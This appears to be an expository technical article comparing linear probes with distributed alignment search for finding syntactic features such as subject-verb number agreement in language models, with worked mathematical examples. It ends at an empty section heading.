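# Distributed alignment search and probe-derived directions for syntactic features

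## Syntactic features as directions in a language model

Linear probes and distributed alignment search (DAS) are methods for locating a grammatical property inside a language model, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Both work on the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence, and both return a direction in the space of those numbers. The probe's direction is the one that best predicts the property. DAS looks for the direction along which swapping values between two sentences best changes the word the model predicts next. Researchers in linguistics and in interpretability (the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs) use both methods to find out whether a model that produces good grammar contains anything that corresponds to a grammatical category.

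### Two sentences and a network

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes training as repeating this prediction over an enormous amount of text. The model's predictions start at chance. After each one, the training procedure compares the output with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody labels subjects or plurals for the model, and it learns whatever grammar it learns because grammar helps with prediction.

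Take two openings and the verb that should follow each:

- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

This is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one feature and are otherwise identical. It comes from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods on English syntax. *CausalGym* adapts SyntaxGym, an older test suite that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones ("The author near the senators are good") to test whether a model favours the correct form. Arora and colleagues kept only the grammatical versions because they wanted a change in the input to cause a matching change in the output. The distractor "senators" is plural and comes right before the verb but doesn't affect the verb's form, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "are" both times.

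Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this process in terms of a residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The residual stream at a token position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its feed-forward part works on each position separately. An activation here means the content of the residual stream at one position after one layer. It is a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

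Both sentences in the minimal pair end in "senators", so they start with the same vector at that position, which is where the model predicts the next word. If the model outputs "is" for one and "are" for the other, attention must have moved information about the subject's number from "author" or "authors" to "senators", possibly through intermediate positions. That information has to travel through the residual stream, which Arora and colleagues call an information bottleneck because in every layer it must hold, at some token position, any input feature that will affect the output.

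Although the activation vector $h$ contains information about subject number, we have no reason to expect one particular entry to represent it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Subject number may therefore be spread over all $d$ entries in some fixed proportion. A direction is a unit vector $a$ that specifies such a proportion, and the activation's value along it is $a \cdot h = a_1h_1 + \dots + a_dh_d$.

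### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features correspond to directions is older than transformers. In early word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though gender were a constant offset. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to say that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. For a binary feature such as whether the subject is singular or plural, this means there is a unit vector $a$ such that, for an activation $h$, $a \cdot h$ is high when the subject is plural and low when it is singular, with a threshold between. Setting $a \cdot h$ to its plural value should then be enough to make the rest of the model proceed as if the subject were plural. Arora and colleagues rely on this hypothesis when they restrict every method in their benchmark to one direction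 per feature.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features that can be both stored linearly in a layer and recovered by a linear readout grows exponentially with the layer's number of neurons, so space is less of a constraint than it seems.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, since transformers represent the days of the week on a circle, for example. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it allows some features to be non-linear. They therefore propose tying each claim to a particular model, location, feature and dataset. The choice of feature alone can determine whether a claim holds. In a network that had learned to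 predict moves in the board game Othello, linear classifiers did poorly at telling black pieces from white (62–75% accuracy) but almost perfectly at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's (99%). So "subject number is linear" is shorthand for a claim about, say, the activation at "senators" after the eighth layer of one named model, over sentences built like the pair above.

Even when stated in full, the claim is ambiguous. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a representation is formed (a linear function can recover the feature from the activation) and whether it is used (later layers depend on it to produce the output). Much of the literature conflates the two, although different methods are used to study each.

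### What a probe shows, and what it leaves open

A probe tests whether a model forms a representation of a feature such as subject number. An experimenter runs several hundred sentences through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, labels each one singular or plural, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. The model's weights stay fixed. If the classifier is linear, its weight vector, scaled to length one, is a direction for subject number. High accuracy on new sentences means the activation contains information about number that a linear function can extract.

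The best-known result of this kind in syntax concerns whole parse trees. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the subject "chef" is one step from "was" in the tree, while "store", the word just before the verb, is four steps away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map $B$ under which the squared distance between two words' vectors, $\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$, matches the number of steps between the words in the tree. They found such maps for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baselines. Hewitt's companion essay, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, adds four example sentences in which the verb stays close to its subject under the map as more plural nouns are added between them. This is suggestive evidence about agreement, but it rests on only four sentences. The essay also cautions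 that a probe tests whether a model encodes syntax in a manner the probe can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned syntax.

A probe can recover information that a network does not use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers and returns their sum. Its three hidden units compute $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers $x+y$ with perfect accuracy, but setting that unit to 900 would leave the output at 6. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

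A linear probe can detect a property in a trained model that the model does not appear to use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the model's representations. They trained a linear classifier for the property on BERT's final representations, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered representations. Deleting coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Deleting phrase boundaries did not reduce accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after, even though a linear probe could tell whether a word began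 a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer.

Those figures come from a setting in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as BERT's training does, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, so BERT seems to make at least a little use of phrase boundaries. They removed this information at the last step before the output, and they suggest that BERT may well have used it earlier. Still, across their six properties, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it lowered BERT's accuracy. Six properties is a small sample, but it gives no support for inferring a property's importance from probe accuracy.

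### Interchange interventions

Deleting a direction is a crude way to test whether the model uses it, because the resulting vector lacks something every normal vector contains. An interchange intervention instead replaces the value along that direction with one the model produced on another sentence. Geiger and colleagues use this intervention as the basis for a method they call causal abstraction.

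The method starts from a guess about how the network does its task, written as a small causal model. For an adding network, the guess might be that it first computes $S = x+y$ and then adds $z$. $S$ is a high-level causal variable, meaning a quantity in the simple model that may or may not correspond to some part of the network. We run the simple model on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but give $S$ the value 9, which it has on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The output is 9 + 3 = 12. We then run the network on the base, but replace the activation at the place suspected of holding $x+y$ with the activation from the source. If the output is 12, the network matches the simple model on this pair. If interventions on the two agree for every pair and every variable, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. The hand-built network from before fails on this pair, since swapping its first unit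 leaves the output at 6.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the intervention as giving the output for the base, except that the chosen variables take the values they would have if the source were the input. For the minimal pair, the simple model needs only one variable, the subject's number, which the subject sets and which determines the verb. If the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators", an intervention that exchanges number should make the language model continue the base with "are", even though the subject in the input is still "author".

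The simplest version, called a full swap or activation patching, replaces the whole activation vector at one position and layer. Repeating it over all layers and positions gives a map of where the relevant information is. The result is trivial at the embedding and the last layer. Swapping the embedding of "author" for that of "authors" turns the base into the source, and swapping the last layer's vector at "senators" copies the source's prediction directly. In the layers between, a full swap can show that the vector at some position matters, but it transfers every difference between the two vectors, so it cannot show which part caused the effect.

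To test a single direction, one exchanges only the coordinate along it:

$$h_b \;\rightarrow\; h_b + (a \cdot h_s - a \cdot h_b)\,a$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations from the base and the source. In a two-dimensional example, let $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h_b = (2, 1)$ and $h_s = (-1, -0.5)$. The base's value along $a$ is 2 and the source's is −1. The intervention moves the base by −3 along $a$, to (0.2, −1.4), so that its value along $a$ is also −1. The base's component perpendicular to $a$ doesn't change. Replacing the whole activation would instead give (−1, −0.5). *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory of such distributed interchange interventions, in which the variable is spread across many neurons.

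Geiger and colleagues also compared probes with full interchange interventions. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using artificial sentences full of quantifiers and negation, and then looked for where it represents the logical relation between the two object phrases. Probes detected that relation at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions, a much stricter test, succeeded at only a few. Even at those locations, BERT matched the simple model on only a subset of the examples, so this is evidence of only partial correspondence.

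### Measuring the effect

An intervention seldom flips a prediction cleanly; it shifts probabilities. Arora and colleagues measure the shift with a log odds-ratio. Write $y_b$ for the base's next word ("is"), $y_s$ for the source's ("are"), $p$ for the untouched model and $p^*$ for the model under intervention:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^*(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

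Suppose the original model assigns "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" a probability of 0.02 after "The author near the senators". The first fraction is 0.40/0.02 = 20. If the intervention changes the probability of "is" to 0.05 and of "are" to 0.20, the second fraction is 0.20/0.05 = 4. The product is 80, and its natural logarithm is about 4.4. If the intervention had no effect, the second fraction would be 0.02/0.40 = 1/20, so the product would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

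On this measure, an intervention that leaves "is" at 0.30 and "are" at 0.15 scores a respectable 2.3, although the model still favours "is". The measure also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an intervention that lowered "is" to 0.0005 and "are" to 0.002 would score 4.4, the same as the first intervention, even though nearly all of the probability would have gone to other words.

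This method can be used to swap values between two sentences along any direction, including a probe's, and measure how much the output changes. Results from outside syntax suggest that the direction that best predicts a feature may not be the one that best controls the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three language models. In every model, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best steered the model, that is, changed its behaviour when added to the activation. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which deals with conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 on the measure of steering success, compared with 0.530 for an average of four probes. Both works add a vector instead of exchanging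 a value between two sentences, so neither settles whether the best predicting and best controlling directions coincide for subject number or any other syntactic feature.

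## How distributed alignment search and probes each find a direction

Any unit vector, even a random one, can serve as the direction $a$ in an interchange intervention. DAS starts with an arbitrary vector, runs the intervention, and adjusts the vector based on the language model's resulting predictions. A probe's vector comes from recorded activations and is final before any intervention is run.

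### Learning a direction by swapping

The simplest form of DAS, which Arora and colleagues use, learns one direction for one feature at one site. For subject number it goes like this:

1. Choose a site, meaning a layer and a token position, such as "senators" after the eighth layer.
2. Fill a vector $a$ with random numbers and scale it to length one.
3. Run the model on a base ("The author near the senators") and a source ("The authors near the senators"), and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the site.
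4. Replace the base's activation with $h_b + ((h_s - h_b)\cdot a)\,a$ and let the remaining layers run on the result.
5. Compute the loss $-\log p^*(\text{are} \mid b, s)$, where $p^*$ is the model under intervention and "are" is the source's next word.
6. Change $a$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, rescale it to length one, and leave all the model's own parameters as they were.
7. Go back to step 3 with new pairs.

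The loss in step 5, called cross-entropy, is 0 when the model gives "are" a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The target is the word that English grammar requires after the source, whether or not the model would have predicted it. The same $a$ has to work for every training pair, including any pairs made by swapping the base and source of another pair. Each site needs a separate search for $a$.

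Step 6 needs the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $a$. Write $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered activation, which backpropagation computes by working down from the output through the frozen layers. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_a L = (a \cdot \Delta)\,g + (g \cdot a)\,\Delta$$

The vector $\Delta$ depends on how the two sentences differ at the site, and $g$ depends on what the later layers do with the activation. Each update combines $\Delta$ and $g$, which is one reason DAS and a probe can find different directions.

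Suppose again that $h_b = (2, 1)$ and $h_s = (-1, -0.5)$. The vocabulary contains only "is" and "are", and the layers above the site set the log odds of "are" over "is" to −2 times the second coordinate. On the base the log odds are −2, so the probability of "are" is 0.12. The search starts from $a = (1, 0)$. The swap gives (−1, 1), and the probability of "are" stays at 0.12 because the second coordinate hasn't changed, even though a classifier could tell $h_b$ and $h_s$ apart by their first coordinate. The gradient is (0, −5.3). A step with learning rate 0.05, followed by rescaling, changes $a$ to (0.97, 0.26). The swap now gives (−1.17, 0.16), and the probability of "are" rises to 0.42.

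Without the rescaling, training could raise the probability of "are" just by stretching $a$. For example, if $a$ had length 2, the formula in step 4 would move the base four times the distance to the source's value.

### Other losses

Step 5 also works with other losses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the main ones. Below, $o_y$ is the model's raw score (logit) for word $y$ under intervention.

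- **Cross-entropy**, $-\log p^*(y_s \mid b, s)$, is the usual choice.
- **Logit difference**, $o_{y_b} - o_{y_s}$, falls without limit as the source's word gains on the base's.
- **Squared error**, $(e - T)^2$, compares $e$, the log odds-ratio of the swap, with $T$, the log odds-ratio that results from replacing the whole input with the source.
- **Distribution matching**, in a variant called CDAS, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's next-token distribution under intervention and its distribution on the source.

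Tanyel and Ayvaz call the logit difference effect-seeking because a larger effect always lowers the loss. They put cross-entropy in the same group, although its loss falls by less and less as the probability of the source's word approaches 1. Squared error is target-aimed because it penalises overshooting $T$ as much as falling short of it. Distribution matching also has a target, which is the model's own behaviour on the source.

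Cross-entropy and the logit difference can score the same swap differently. Two swaps of the same pair with equal log odds-ratios also have equal logit differences, but the cross-entropy is 1.6 if "are" ends up with probability 0.20 and 6.2 if it ends up with 0.002 because other words have taken most of the probability. Training with cross-entropy therefore penalises moving probability to other words, which the log odds-ratio, the usual test score, does not measure. However, lowering the probability of "is" barely reduces cross-entropy once "is" is already improbable.

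Research on syntax has mostly used cross-entropy to train DAS. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses it to train one-dimensional DAS on pairs such as "I know that the man liked", where the target is "him", and "I know who the man liked", where the target is a full stop. The procedure is the same as for subject number except for the sentences and target words.

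### From one direction to a rotation

A single direction suits a single binary feature. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS in a more general form that can handle several variables at once and give each of them more than one dimension. Gradient descent learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the activation into new coordinates $Rh$ without stretching it. The experimenter assigns a block of the new coordinates to each variable, $Y_1$ to the first, $Y_2$ to the second and so on, and leaves the rest, $Y_0$, unassigned. With one source $s_j$ per variable, the intervention is

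$$h_b \;\rightarrow\; R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R h_b) + \sum_{j} \mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}(R h_{s_j})\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{Y}$ keeps the coordinates in block $Y$ and sets the others to zero. In words: rotate all the activations, take each variable's block from its own source and everything else from the base, and rotate back. With one variable and a block of one coordinate, only one row of $R$ matters. That row is $a$, and the formula reduces to the one-dimensional swap. A block of $k$ coordinates gives $h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$, where the columns of $P$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors. When $k$ equals the full dimension $d$, this is a full swap.

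Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation is needed with a network of two hidden units that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the two units add up to more than 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 on the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1). Changing the first input of (0, 1) to 1 should produce "true", but taking the first unit from the source (1, 1) and the second from the base (0, 1) gives a sum of 1.54, so the output is "false". If we first rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees, they match the inputs exactly. Swapping the first rotated coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and the output is "true". The network has a separate variable for each input, but both lie along rotated directions that a search restricted to individual neurons would miss.

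### Interchange intervention accuracy

To score a rotation, Geiger and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches that of the hypothesised causal model:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{causal model's output after the swap}\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of base–source pairs, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. IIA is stricter than the log odds-ratio because a swap must change the answer to count as a success. If "is" is still more likely than "are" after the swap, the swap fails, however much the gap has narrowed. IIA is also coarser because it scores narrow and wide wins the same. A small change in $R$ usually leaves every answer unchanged, so IIA provides no useful gradient, and training uses cross-entropy instead.

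Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that had learned to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, C) is false because only one does. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. In the first of three layers, DAS reached an IIA of 100% with 8 of the 16 dimensions for each equality variable, and 88% with one dimension each. The best assignment of whole neurons found in a limited brute-force search reached 60%. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, scored about 50%, or chance. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on training data, so they somewhat overstate performance. The comparison between the hypotheses is still informative, because DAS had the same freedom to fit the rival hypothesis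 and failed to do so.

Geiger and colleagues' second network was a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached 100% IIA for a causal model with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. They then trained a second rotation within the block aligned with the entailment variable and found that it split into the identities of the two words with 98% IIA. So the block contained the two words, and the network had not yet computed the relation between them. The same test on the equality network gave 51%, meaning that its equality variable did not break down into the identities of the two objects.

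Perfect IIA therefore does not show which variable a subspace encodes. A direction that changes "is" to "are" might also be ambiguous, encoding either the subject's number or a verb form the model has already selected.

The search is fairly quick. It took 502 seconds on the equality task. Trying 32 hand-picked groups of neurons took 31 seconds, but Geiger and colleagues estimate that trying every group would have taken $6 \times 10^8$ seconds, or about 19 years.

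### Learning the size of the subspace

In this form of DAS, the experimenter still has to choose $k$. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, a complete search would mean training once for every $k$ from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, remove this step with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the boundaries between blocks together with the rotation. For a variable whose block runs from boundary $b_j$ to boundary $b_{j+1}$, the rotated coordinate number $i$ gets the weight

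$$M_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\Big)\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\Big)$$

A weight of 1 takes the coordinate from the source, a weight of 0 keeps the base's value, and a weight in between blends the two. The temperature $\beta$ starts high and falls during training. With boundaries at 0 and 3 and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.64 for coordinate 2 and 0.26 for coordinate 4, so gradient descent can still shift the boundary smoothly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are nearly 1 or 0. Wu and colleagues round them to 1 or 0 for the final test.

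They applied this to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told it to say yes only if a price fell between two given amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time. The hypothesis that Alpaca checks the price against the lower bound fit well (highest IIA 90%), as did the hypothesis that it checks both bounds separately (86%). The hypotheses that it measures the distance from the midpoint or treats the price bracket as a single unit reached only 70% and 72%. For the hypothesis with both bounds, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut the IIA at one of the best sites from 83% to 53%. In successful runs, each variable needed 5–10% of the representation, or roughly 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions.

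Boundless DAS learns the size of the subspace, but the subspace it finds may be large or ineffective. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports using Boundless DAS to search two versions of a model for the carried digit in multi-digit arithmetic. The learned subspaces filled about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping them produced the exact counterfactual answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of test cases. Wu and colleagues note that such a failure can't prove the variable is absent, because the model might represent it non-linearly or the hypothesised causal model might be wrong.

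Current work uses both versions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns the size of the subspace to study how models choose pronouns, while *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) fixes it at one dimension because its variables are binary. A single direction is also much lighter to train, with 4,096 entries compared with 16.8 million in a full rotation of Alpaca's activations.

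### Directions from activations alone

The other methods start from activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ recorded at one site. The labelled methods also need a class for each activation, such as $y_i = 0$ for a singular subject and $y_i = 1$ for a plural one.

A **logistic probe** estimates the probability that the subject is plural as

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

and chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ to minimise

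$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log q(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-q(h_i))\,\big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

The sum is the cross-entropy of the labels, and the last term penalises large weights. The direction is $a = w/\|w\|$. $\lambda$ affects both the direction and the length of $w$. With a very heavy penalty, the probe's direction approaches the difference-in-means direction.

**Difference-in-means** needs no optimisation. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations of the plural and singular sentences, the direction is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, scaled to length one.

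**Linear discriminant analysis** (LDA) assumes that the activations of each class follow a normal distribution and that both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, scaled to length one. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot within each class. If there are fewer sentences than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the software must use an approximation.

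Two further methods ignore the labels. **Principal component analysis** (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most:

$$a = \arg\max_{\|a\|=1} \sum_i \big(a \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all the activations. **2-means clustering** divides the activations into two groups so as to minimise the sum of squared distances to each group's centre, and takes the difference between the two centres as its direction. Both recover subject number only if number is the main way in which the activations at the site differ. Minimal pairs don't ensure this, since the nouns vary from one pair to the next.

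### One swap for every method

To test a probe causally, one substitutes its direction $w/\|w\|$ for $a$ in the formula from step 4. The constant $c$ has no effect, because the formula uses only the difference between the two activations. The sign of the direction has no effect either, because replacing $a$ with $-a$ changes two signs that cancel. This is useful for PCA, which does not determine which end of its direction is plural.

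The comparison is fair in form because every method supplies one unit vector, and the experimenter performs the same swap on the same test pairs and measures the result with the same score. The source's value fixes how far the activation moves, which is an advantage over steering, where the experimenter has to choose the strength. DAS also has no more parameters to fit than the probe, since both directions have $d$ entries.

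What goes into each search is less equal:

| Method | Class labels | Base–source pairs | Model's output | What it optimises | Cost at one site, once activations are recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS (one dimension) | As target words | Yes | Yes | Probability of the source's next word after the swap | A forward and backward pass through the later layers at every training step |
| Logistic probe | Yes | No | No | Probability of the correct label | An iterative fit to the recorded activations |
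| Difference-in-means | Yes | No | No | Nothing; it is a formula | Two averages |
| LDA | Yes | No | No | Separation of the class averages relative to the spread within classes | Two averages and the inverse of a $d \times d$ matrix |
| PCA | No | No | No | Variance along the direction | The leading eigenvector of a $d \times d$ matrix |
| 2-means | No | No | No | Closeness of activations to their group's centre | Repeated regrouping of the activations |

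Only DAS uses the model's output during training. Leaving aside the penalty, the probe's gradient for one sentence is $(q(h) - y)\,h$, which depends only on the activation, its label and the probe's current prediction. The gradient for DAS also contains $g$, which is backpropagated from the output through every layer above the site. If those layers were replaced with random ones, the probe, difference-in-means, LDA, PCA and 2-means would return the same directions, but DAS would in general return a different one. When the test score is the effect on the model's next word, DAS has trained on something very close to the test, while the other methods use no information about that effect.

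Some methods use the output, but to a lesser degree than DAS. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one that learns which of an activation's existing dimensions to swap. Like DAS, it trains on the outcome of interventions, but it can only select dimensions, not build new directions. One task was to locate the variable that stores the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS reached an IIA of 77%, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons, 52% for selected principal components and 44% for full swaps. Full swaps have a disadvantage here that they don't have on minimal pairs, because they also transfer the answer itself, which this task requires keeping separate from its position. Mueller and colleagues find DAS's lead unsurprising because it is the only method in their comparison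 that learns its directions with supervision from the causal model. They did not include linear probes.

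## Why the best predictor and the strongest intervention can be different directions

In a one-dimensional swap, the vector $a$ is used both to measure how far the source differs from the base and to set the line along which the base's activation moves. Training a probe improves only the measurement, while DAS adjusts $a$ for the combined result of both steps. The two methods can therefore find different vectors, even if everything above the site is linear.

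### The effect of a swap, to first order

Write $\delta = h_s - h_b$ for the difference between the source's and the base's activations. Let $g$ be the gradient, at the base's activation, of the model's preference for the source's word, $\log p(\text{are}) - \log p(\text{is})$. A small step $v$ in activation space changes this preference by about $g \cdot v$. The swap takes the step $(a \cdot \delta)\,a$, so its effect is

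$$E(a) \approx (g \cdot a)(a \cdot \delta)$$

$E$ is the log odds ratio. The formula and the results derived from it below are approximations made for this comparison, not a published theorem.

A full swap moves the base activation by $\delta$ and has the effect $g \cdot \delta$. Swapping only along $\delta/|\delta|$ does the same thing, because moving the base activation by $|\delta|$ in that direction turns it into the source's.

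Some other direction usually does better. Any part of $a$ outside the plane of $g$ and $\delta$ is wasted length, so let $a$ lie in that plane. If the angle between $g$ and $\delta$ is $\theta$ and the angle from $\delta$ to $a$ is $\varphi$, then

$$E = |g||\delta|\cos\varphi\,\cos(\theta-\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}|g||\delta|\big(\cos\theta + \cos(2\varphi - \theta)\big)$$

This is largest at $\varphi = \theta/2$. The strongest direction bisects the angle between $g$ and $\delta$, and its effect is

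$$E_{\max} = \frac{|g||\delta| + g\cdot\delta}{2}$$

This effect is at least as large as that of a full swap, because $g \cdot \delta$ is never larger than $|g||\delta|$. It is 1.5 times as large when the angle between $g$ and $\delta$ is 60°, and 3.4 times as large at 80°. A partial swap can have a larger effect than a full one because the full swap also moves the activation by the remaining component, $\delta - (a\cdot\delta)\,a$, which lowers the preference.

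The formula gives a positive maximum even when $g \cdot \delta = 0$ and a full swap does nothing. Take $\delta = (2, 0)$ and $g = (0, 4)$. The two sentences differ only in the first coordinate, and the later layers respond only to the second. A swap along (0.71, 0.71) still has an effect of 4, because it turns part of the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. The dispute over "interpretability illusions" stems from this possibility, and it also bears on how much DAS gains from its access to the output. A random direction typically has almost no effect in a model with 4,096 dimensions, because the average of $E(a)$ over all unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is $g \cdot \delta / d$.

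This first-order picture simplifies real DAS. The layers above the site are non-linear, the step may be too large for a first-order approximation, and further gains reduce cross-entropy less and less once the source's word is likely. DAS also has to find one direction for many pairs. If $\delta$ is the same for all of them, only the average of their gradients matters, and components specific to one pair's gradient tend to cancel out. Mueller and colleagues implement the general version, which learns $k$ perpendicular vectors together. In the first-order picture, extra vectors can't raise the maximum for a single pair, so they are useful only because pairs differ.

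### A worked example

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and that each plural sentence's activation is that of its singular partner plus $\delta = (2, 0)$. Within each class the activations follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the gradient is $g = (3, 4)$ everywhere. Singular and plural sentences are equally common, and each classifier puts its threshold halfway between the class averages.

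| Direction | $a$ | Accuracy as a classifier | $a\cdot\delta$ | $g\cdot a$ | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA probe | (0.71, −0.71) | 84% | 1.41 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Difference-in-means | (1, 0) | 76% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Gradient | (0.6, 0.8) | 65% | 1.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Strongest swap | (0.89, 0.45) | 71% | 1.79 | 4.47 | 8 |

The best classifier has the worst intervention effect, because inserting the plural value makes "are" less likely. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about number. But within each class it is positively correlated with the first coordinate, so the LDA probe gives it a large negative weight, which cancels some of the noise in the first. Using the same vector for a swap moves the base by (1, −1). The change in the first coordinate raises the preference for "are" by 3, but the change in the second lowers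 it by 4.

The strongest intervention direction includes the second coordinate with a positive sign. This makes it a worse classifier than difference-in-means, because the noise in the two coordinates adds up, but it also moves the activation towards something the later layers respond to. The probe's direction depends on $\delta$ and $\Sigma$, while the strongest swap depends on $\delta$ and $g$, and this setup does not constrain how $\Sigma$ and $g$ are related.

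### Filters and patterns

In classifiers trained on brain recordings, as in probes, the weights that best predict a signal can differ from the direction in which the signal appears. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. In its simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is present only in the first channel. A surgeon who used the filter's weights to locate a brain function might therefore operate in the wrong place.

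For a single signal, Haufe and colleagues show that one can convert a filter $w$ into its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of all the data:

$$\text{pattern} \propto \Sigma_h\, w$$

The covariance here includes the difference between the classes as well as the spread within them. In the worked example it is

$$\Sigma_h = \Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta\delta^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

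Multiplying the probe's (1, −1) by this matrix gives (2, 0), which is $\delta$. Sadeghi and Becker show that an LDA probe's pattern is always the difference-in-means direction. We can therefore use the probe to read the feature from an activation, and difference-in-means to describe how the activation changes when the feature changes.

This makes difference-in-means the more natural choice for an intervention, but it doesn't guarantee an effect. A pattern describes the activations at the site, and the output of the layers above may not depend on it. If $g \cdot \delta = 0$, swapping along difference-in-means does nothing. Researchers can check this in a language model, which they usually can't do with recordings of a brain.

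### Readers and writers at the output layer

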